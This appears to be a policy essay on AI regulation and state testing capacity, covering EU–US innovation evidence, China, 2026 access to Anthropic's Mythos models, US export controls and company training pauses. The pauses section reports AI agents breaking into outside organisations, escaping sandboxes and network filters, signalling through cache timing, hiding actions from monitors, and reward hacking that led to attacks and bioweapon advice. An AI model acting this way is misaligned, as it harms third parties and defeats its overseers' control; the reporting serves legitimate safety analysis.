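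Surveys and open letters are even weaker evidence. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) mentions letters in which executives warned that the AI Act would lead companies to leave the EU. Executives lose nothing by making such a warning, and it may win them a softer law. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act, but two days later said it had no plans to leave. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, which may be enough to find confusing clauses but can't show how many companies a law has driven away.

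### Why Europe was already behind

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that the weakness of Europe's technology industry has older causes than the digital rules people blame for it. One cause is that European companies rely more on banks, which seldom lend to start-ups without profits or collateral, and Europe has fewer large venture funds. Another is that language and national law divide the market, so a company has to adapt its product repeatedly to reach as many customers as an American rival has at home. Insolvency law also discourages founders, who in some countries suffer the consequences of a failed company for years. Finally, the United States has been much better at attracting talented people from abroad.

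Bradford's strongest argument is about timing. Amazon, Google and Facebook started between 1994 and 2004, long before the GDPR, and Europe produced no equivalents in those years. According to Tomić and Dragičević, European companies in digital services spent 15 to 18 percent as much on research as American ones between 2010 and 2022. The ratio was already that low eight years before the GDPR took effect, and it did not noticeably fall afterwards. The GDPR cannot have caused a gap that existed before it, though it may have made the gap harder to close.

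The same authors try to measure how much each cause contributes. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they divide up the difference between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy:

| Factor | Share of the gap it explains |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51 percent |
| Mix of industries | 48 percent |
| Public research spending | 34 percent |
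| Venture capital | 12 percent |
| Size of the integrated market | 8 percent |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7 percent |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap. The last figure, which has attracted attention, comes from a general OECD index of product market regulation that captures little about rules on data or AI. The method may also understate regulation's effect. If strict rules kept Europe from developing a large technology sector, the damage would appear in the table under the mix of industries.

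Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gives regulation more of the blame in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report he wrote for the European Commission. He argues that the cumulative burden of compliance diverts money from research to paperwork. But he agrees with Bradford about capital and fragmented markets. He reports that nearly 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over a billion dollars moved their headquarters abroad. Most went to the United States, where they could find larger investors and a larger market. These departures do not show that AI rules drove the companies out.

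The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A company with plenty of money can hire lawyers and wait for an approval, while a poorly funded one may run out of cash. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI now attracts nearly half of all venture capital worldwide, so a region with little venture capital is at a particular disadvantage in AI. The same rule may therefore do more damage in Europe than in California. Even Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), which supports the AI Act, argues that the Act will reduce Europe's reliance on American companies only if governments also reform capital markets.

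### China

China is the hardest case for the claim that heavy rules shrink an AI industry, because it has heavy rules and one of the world's two strongest AI industries. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the government. In August 2023 China extended registration to generative AI services that could influence public opinion and required a security assessment. These services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content such as calls to overthrow the state.

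Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material, visibly and with hidden data in the file. Rules on AI services that imitate human interaction followed in July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents ahead of the rules, so these laws do remove products from the market.

Preparing for an assessment takes a lot of work. Technical guidance from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

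Yet Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which in the company's own tests roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 four months earlier.

China's AI industry has been able to grow under these rules largely because they mainly restrict public release. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A company needs no permission to train a frontier model and can study it privately for as long as it likes. Companies must obtain their training data legally, but the government softened the data rules before adopting them. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final version only requires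 them to take steps to improve it. China therefore shows that an AI industry can grow under strict limits on release, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a ban on training.

China's AI industry has also benefited from a huge domestic market, many engineers and a government that wants it to succeed. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, which protects Chinese companies from a strong competitor. But American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, so its companies might trail by a few months even without any domestic rules. Outsiders cannot tell how much further these companies would have got with lighter regulation.

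The capacity argument also depends on whether a large industry under such rules learns about AI's dangers. The tests the government requires mostly concern content, including political content, so companies have a strong reason to get good at controlling a model's output. They have less legal reason to find out whether the model could deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon.

Some Chinese researchers study those dangers anyway. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. In a companion report, researchers tested recent models for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and for deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed the framework's "red lines", the limits beyond which a risk counts as intolerable.

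Chinese companies also help foreign researchers by letting anyone download their models. Alibaba's Qwen models appear in the studies of emergent misalignment and automated repair described earlier. But outsiders know little about what Chinese companies learn in private, so published research is a poor guide to how well the country understands its own models.

### When companies leave and when rules travel

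People who make the capacity argument often warn that strict rules will only move dangerous work abroad. For that to happen, researchers must be willing and able to emigrate, and the company must find enough computing power in a country with looser rules. Frontier AI meets these conditions better than most industries do, because its most valuable employees are few and a company can rent computers in another country.

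The move must also free the company from the rule, which depends on what the rule restricts. If a country bans training on its territory, a company can train its model elsewhere. If the country instead limits which models companies may sell there, a company based abroad must still comply or give up the market. The GDPR works this way, and European regulators fined WhatsApp, which belongs to the American company Meta, €225 million under it.

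| Rule | How a company could avoid it | What the country may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training within the country | Train the model abroad | Researchers, computing power and the developer itself |
| Limit on sale or use within the country | Give up local customers | Products and access, though the developer may stay |
| Ban on selling models trained without approval, wherever that happened | Give up local customers | Products and access, and possibly developers who can do without the market |

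The last rule in the table would let a country influence training beyond its borders only if its market were too valuable for companies to abandon. A small country that adopted the rule would probably lose access to the products instead.

Bradford calls the EU's ability to spread its rules in this way the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and selling the same product everywhere may be cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that some researchers expect the AI Act to become a global standard in practice for this reason. Funcas warns that postponing parts of the act weakens the effect.

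Whether a European rule affects users elsewhere depends on how easily a company can treat Europe separately. A company can easily switch off a feature for European users. Meta and Apple have both cited EU rules in connection with their release of AI models and features there, according to Tomić and Dragičević. A duty to test a model before release is harder to confine to one region. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to run the tests only once, and users everywhere benefit from any fault it corrects. So rules that produce knowledge about a model may have more effect outside Europe than bans on particular uses.

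The Brussels effect also complicates the studies that compare Europe with America, because American companies with European customers had to obey the GDPR too. If that reduced investment in them, the 26.1 percent fall is only the additional loss to European ventures, and the law reduced investment by more in total.

If a country's rules also influence companies abroad, it can control some of the risk from foreign AI without an industry of its own, which weakens the warning about companies relocating. But it still needs access to foreign models and people who can judge whether a foreign company's tests are any good. Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public everywhere, so Europe's difficulty in getting access to it had little to do with companies avoiding European rules.

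In October 2026, Mistral and DeepL, which both train their own models, argued publicly with the legal software company Legora over whether Europe should build frontier models. A company that sells software to lawyers can do well with the best model it can buy, wherever that model was trained. A country full of such companies would have plenty of start-ups, apps and investment, which economists have mostly counted, but might have few people who had trained a frontier model.

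## Which governments could test the strongest models in 2026

A country that trains no frontier models has to study other countries' models, which requires permission. In 2026 several governments wanted to examine Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Britain tested it almost immediately. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited until September for access, and by then Britain was also having trouble getting it.

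### Who tested Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, in April. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic let 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, use the model, along with 40 other organisations it did not name. They were supposed to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got a similar tool.

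Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI said it was in talks. It had learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, was already talking to Anthropic about a voluntary code of practice, but nobody would say whether those talks covered Mythos.

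UK AISI had meanwhile tested Mythos Preview and published its results, so the British could check the account of the danger that the Germans had to accept from Anthropic. The institute judged the model a significant advance on earlier ones in cybersecurity, but could not say whether it could successfully attack well-defended systems. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings.

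In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not tell reporters whether the Commission had asked for it. He also could not say which EU body would use OpenAI's model, or how it would keep the model out of the wrong hands. An attacker who broke into a tester's account could use the model too, so a company may have good reason to hesitate until a government has settled such questions.

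Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. The two sides then argued for months over what kind of access to give, and new American restrictions complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which selected partners had received three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get access to it.

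| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it and published results | Germany's BSI held talks but could not test it |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Studied it, though the dates are unclear | ENISA gained access by September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access at release | No access at release |

Anthropic's first partners had been repairing software with Mythos for five months before ENISA, which helps European organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, could confirm that it was testing the model. A late test is still useful because attackers may later get tools of similar strength, but it leaves less time to prepare for them.

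### The testers' staff and money

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to The Decoder, it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and by April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. It can pay more than standard government rates and has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

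The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they also have to administer the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, just before the Office gained the power to demand access to frontier models. This count is not quite comparable with Britain's, which covers all the technical staff of an institute rather than a single unit. Even so, Britain alone seems to have far more people who test models than the Commission does.

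Money is only part of the reason. In the autumn of 2025 the AI Office had vacant leadership posts, rigid pay scales that put off people from private companies, and a hiring process so slow that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. None of these problems comes from strict AI rules, and a government could fix its hiring while keeping the rules. France and Spain have also set up their own AI safety bodies, so Europe has public expertise beyond the AI Office's staff, though it is more scattered.

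### The American export order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Companies could choose whether to take part (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public, and a filter passed requests that looked dangerous, such as those about sensitive areas of cybersecurity or biology, to a weaker model (The Indian Express, *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group could use it.

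On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that placed both models under export controls. The company then needed a licence to give any foreign person access, wherever that person was, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

It did not cover American users. But Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) illustrates the problem in its advice to companies. Many customers build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of whoever was using that software.

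The government was worried about a jailbreak. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the method as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its faults, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

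Someone found this possible weakness within three days of Fable 5's public release, which is roughly how learning by doing is meant to work. The order then prevented outsiders from looking for more weaknesses.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the order, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards and to testing arrangements with federal agencies.

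OpenAI met similar resistance and on 26 June released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The June order was heavy regulation from the country with the strongest AI industry. Within hours, it reduced outsiders' ability to study the models, without first driving away any companies or researchers. American universities lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The order could also have interrupted safety research inside Anthropic, depending on how many of its safety researchers were foreign.

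The order did not last long, though, and it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from studying the models. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, the order kept attackers from using it while Anthropic improved its safeguards. Advocates of early restriction expect this benefit from a delay. If Anthropic was right that an attacker could have done the same things with GPT-5.5, the order achieved little.

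The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. When the department wrote to Anthropic, it apparently assumed it already had authority over remote access, but a bill before Congress would give it that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Whether Britain lost access

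UK AISI's access to both models was probably interrupted in June, but there is no direct confirmation of this. The institute is a foreign body, so the June order required Anthropic to have a licence to let it use either model. Anthropic had also switched the models off for all its customers. However, neither law firm's account mentions the institute, and a government tester might have had a separate arrangement. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute later published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but it could have run the tests before 12 June or after the order ended.

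The evidence is much clearer for September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, its strongest model, only to American organisations. For the first time, Anthropic had left the institute out of its tests before a release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* describes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain still had access to that company's strongest model.

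Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 but could not confirm it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic had said only that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

Later that month, it emerged that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed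 the request to Bloomberg. Neither company said publicly whether it had complied.

A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. This policy is hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had finished examining that model first. Some later reports treat the White House request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but Anthropic had not explained its decision.

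The request had no obvious legal force, but after the June order, either company might have expected stronger action if it refused. If so, the administration could influence who tested a model without relying on the disputed export powers.

A tester in such a case loses less if the company goes on to sell the model. UK AISI could still test Opus 5.5 after its release, as any customer could. But it would be too late to warn Anthropic about a fault before the public started using the model, and the ordinary safeguards would probably be in place during testing. UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 this way, because that model was not on public sale.

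The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These accounts do not say whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

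Narayan was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In August, before Anthropic withheld anything, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access.

### Why Britain was ahead

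People who favour light regulation can point out that Britain has no general AI law and that UK AISI cannot fine anyone. A company that shows the institute a dangerous model runs little legal risk. The company might hesitate to show the same model to the European Commission, which could use what it learned in a later investigation. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as part of Britain's attempt to play a different political role from Brussels, which has regulated technology aggressively.

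However, there is no direct evidence that this was Anthropic's reason. In April the AI Office could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Light regulation did not guarantee access either. India has generally preferred a light approach to AI, but when Anthropic released Mythos 5, it was discussing Mythos Preview with a handful of organisations there and had not shared the model with them.

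The Decoder argues that the main explanation is expertise, not overregulation. On this view, Anthropic gave UK AISI early access because the institute could produce findings useful to the company, and the EU had no comparably skilled body. This fits the difference in staff. But skill and access reinforce each other, since testers improve by testing new models. An early start in 2023 could therefore have grown into a large advantage by 2026, even if Britain and the EU had begun with equally able people.

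Britain's long-standing security ties with the United States may also have helped. The October reversal came after talks between the two governments, and the EU might have found it harder to get the same concession. It is less clear that these ties mattered in April, when Anthropic seems to have made the decision.

The companies also made different choices. OpenAI offered access to the same Commission that had spent several meetings discussing Mythos with Anthropic. Both companies are American and face the same EU law, so neither the law nor the Commission's lack of expertise can explain the difference. The models may have posed different risks, and OpenAI may have seen an advantage in looking more cooperative than its rival.

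Comparing Britain with the EU in April cannot separate these explanations, because the two differed in their laws, testers and relations with Washington. A better comparison would include a country with strict AI rules and a strong testing institute, and another with light rules and no institute. Changes within one place are more informative, because many of the possible causes stay the same.

| Change in 2026 | What stayed the same | Likeliest explanation |
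|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers the EU a model in May, while Anthropic does not | EU law and EU agencies | The companies' own choices |
| UK AISI does not receive Mythos 5.1 in September | British AI law and the institute's expertise | Anthropic's choice or American pressure |
| ENISA is testing Mythos 5 by September | The EU's lack of a frontier developer | Negotiation, possibly helped by new legal powers |
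| Britain regains early access in October | British AI law and the institute's expertise | A change in American policy after lobbying |

Anthropic made its offer in May, before the EU's new enforcement powers took effect in August, so the powers cannot have started the negotiations. They may have helped to conclude them before the Commission announced ENISA's access in September.

In each of these cases, access changed without any known change in the testers' expertise. That suggests expertise alone was not enough to secure access, but it may still have been necessary. An agency that could not run a serious test would gain little from access, and a company would have less reason to offer it.

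The British case is mixed evidence for the capacity argument. UK AISI shows that a government can hire capable people and learn about dangerous models that companies in another country have built. But Britain has an AI industry of its own. The American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and some of the institute's researchers came from the company. A country with no such employer might find it harder to recruit researchers like these, however much it paid.

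The part of the argument about access looks stronger after September. The British had to wait when the American government wanted to examine new models first. The United States had this advantage because the developers were there, as the capacity argument would predict. But the further claim that a country lacks access because of its own heavy rules does not fit Britain, which had introduced none and lost access because of decisions made in America.

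### How Europe could secure access

In April, Daniel Privitera, who runs an AI non-profit in Berlin, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier models. By September a group of experts had written one, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). They took no money or instructions from companies, governments or EU institutions. Some industry experts commented on the drafts but had no vote. Not all contributors endorsed everything in the strategy.

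The strategy argues that Europe needs guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems. It considers both securing access to foreign models and developing European ones, but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Its recommendations to the EU and national governments cover access, economic strength and safety.

A guarantee would have to bind the American government as well as the developer. In June, a contract with Anthropic would not have helped a European agency, because Anthropic could not lawfully have honoured it without a licence. Europe would need a commitment from Washington and some way to deter Washington from breaking it. The reversal in October shows that an ally can persuade Washington to restore access, but not that the next administration, or even the current one, will keep its word during a crisis.

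European models would avoid this dependence only if they kept up with the frontier. Otherwise European testers would have complete access to a weaker system but would still need permission to examine the strongest one. Building European models might still be worth the expense for reasons other than learning about the most dangerous models, such as keeping hospitals and companies running if America cut off its models again.

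Testing a model can also require different access from using it. A guarantee that Europeans could buy Fable 5 would be very useful to businesses, but less useful to an agency that wanted to measure how well the underlying model can attack computer systems, because Fable 5's filters are meant to block those skills. The agency would need Mythos 5 or something like it.

The American government may not be able to restrict access forever. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the June order with the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed because strong encryption became freely available around the world. Access to a model is easier to restrict when a company like Anthropic keeps it on its own machines and can shut users out, whereas anyone could run an encryption program on an ordinary computer. That control may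 weaken as downloadable models improve.

The same article predicts that the shutdown will encourage supporters of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to keep foreign governments from deciding whether Europe can use important AI systems. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough. A visiting team could repeat a company's test perfectly without learning why the company chose it. Companies also decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and she wants them to disclose those decisions in a common format.

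The EU has also begun to buy some of the expertise it has struggled to hire. In November the AI Office contracted a group led by the consultancy Capgemini, with another consultancy, Wavestone, and LNE, the French national testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the group will develop tests for dangerous cybersecurity skills and assess models when the Office asks. This could be quicker than recruiting officials one at a time, but some of the knowledge will belong to contractors, who may leave when the contract ends. The group also still needs models to test. In October the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

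Some of the newest access has gone to private testers instead of governments. In October Anthropic gave office space to six employees of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. The METR employees cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto its findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Governments usually get less access than this when they test a model over the internet. But Anthropic chose METR, and Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

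Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a law that would make testing compulsory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed private organisations would do the tests, and regulators could block a model's release, its use inside the company or even its training. In the United States, such a law would replace much of the testing that now depends on the companies' consent. British and European testers would still need Washington's permission to see the models, unless the law provided for sharing them with allies.

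## What AI companies' pauses in 2026 were used for

In 2026, the companies that trained the strongest AI models could study them without permission, unlike Britain and the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work that year for safety reasons. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether stopping gives people time to understand AI's dangers, though most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies.

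Developers train a model in stages. During *pretraining*, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. During *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, it practises tasks in settings called *environments* and earns rewards for success. Most of the pauses affected only reinforcement learning.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
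|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments appeared faster than staff could check them | Changes to the environments | Checking and repair | About a month |
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents broke into another company during a test, and a new model looked dangerous | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some research, once staff had secured it | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
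| Anthropic, August | Models had broken into three organisations during tests | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and the riskier reinforcement learning | Less risky training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got onto the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A search for security flaws | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model | Small-scale research | At least six weeks |

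### What staff did with the time

Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its training environments is the best evidence from 2026 that a pause can help people catch up. Some environments let a model earn rewards by cheating, which can make it behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff could no longer check new environments as fast as the company produced them. During the freeze, they rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, which could return only after repair. But the freeze was much narrower than a halt to training, and some faulty environments stayed in use for too long, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

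OpenAI spent its summer pause mostly on security. In July, agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then isolated programs that run code written by models and put more barriers between risky work and the internet. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and to evaluations in which the stronger models use tools. When the monitoring system reports a likely serious breach, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

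Three weeks later, an agent OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also said it would not resume training the model involved, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The halt ended on 1 October, and OpenAI published its account of the work on 23 October.

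During the halt, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they could also pass messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, so the search also helped people outside the company.

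OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, using a stored copy of web pages. Engadget points out that the company has not explained what improvements would justify reconnecting them.

Anthropic's latest pause was still under way in early December. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also required its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. Staff had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic plans to extend the pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

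Most of the work during the pauses made models easier to contain. A company can close a gap in a test system without learning why a model tried to get through it, so the pauses probably improved companies' control of their models more than their understanding of them.

### Where the discoveries came from

In most of these cases, somebody discovered the danger before the company stopped work. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, while using it, the staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the pause to design new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

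Anthropic discovered its three break-ins by reading old records. The earliest had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026). OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic published the results a week after that. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company did not need to halt training for the review because it already had the records.

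OpenAI's September halt is different because the agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. But the search did not require stopping training. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has since reserved computing power to continue the search during training. The halt's main benefit was that frontier models were not training in a leaky system during the search.

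Some research into the causes of bad behaviour requires training models. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test system and attacked other companies' computers. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the original model nor several publicly sold models behaved as badly in the simulated cyberattacks. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause serious misbehaviour, though Anthropic does not claim it was the only cause of the real incidents. A ban on training large models could have prevented the experiment unless it exempted safety research.

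OpenAI also used what it had learned from the attack to design a new test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, and said readers should consider the results alongside evidence that Astra can recognise tests.

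### Pauses that stopped testing

After the break-ins, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the cybersecurity skills of its unreleased models. This was a sensible safety measure, because evaluators run such models with reduced safeguards and the tests had led to the break-ins. But these tests are also how outsiders measure the danger. UK AISI had just shown how useful such work could be when it reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

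The tests had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the next day, so outside testers probably lost some of their time to examine it before release.

However, a few weeks without tests could be worth it if the later tests are safer and easier to interpret. Claude's behaviour in the earlier tests was harder to interpret because it had been told that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic now asks evaluators to tell a model explicitly what it may do and to check that each task has a solution.

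OpenAI's pauses also interrupted evaluations and safety research. In August it was still moving work on Astra to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment research. The company had also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face and restricted researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI (2026). These measures make the prototype harder to steal or misuse, but also harder to experiment on.

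### Outside investigations

OpenAI asked the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour in the attack. METR's review appeared in August, around the same time as OpenAI's technical report. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's investigation, which found that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared systems. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to the research prototype, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol.

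There is no sign that these investigations needed a pause in training. They concerned a past event, so investigators mainly needed access to the records and to people who could explain them. The pause may have given OpenAI's staff more time to help, but the company could have assigned people to the investigations without a pause.

A separate pilot review by METR and Redwood supports this. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The reviewers found the weaknesses because they had access, and outsiders would need access again to confirm the fixes.

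### The case for a longer slowdown

The companies' own pauses lasted weeks. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from staff at frontier AI companies, went further and called for more coordination over the speed of development. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. Anthropic says that a single company can put safety before speed in its own work, but needs to coordinate with others to keep competition from lowering everyone's standards.

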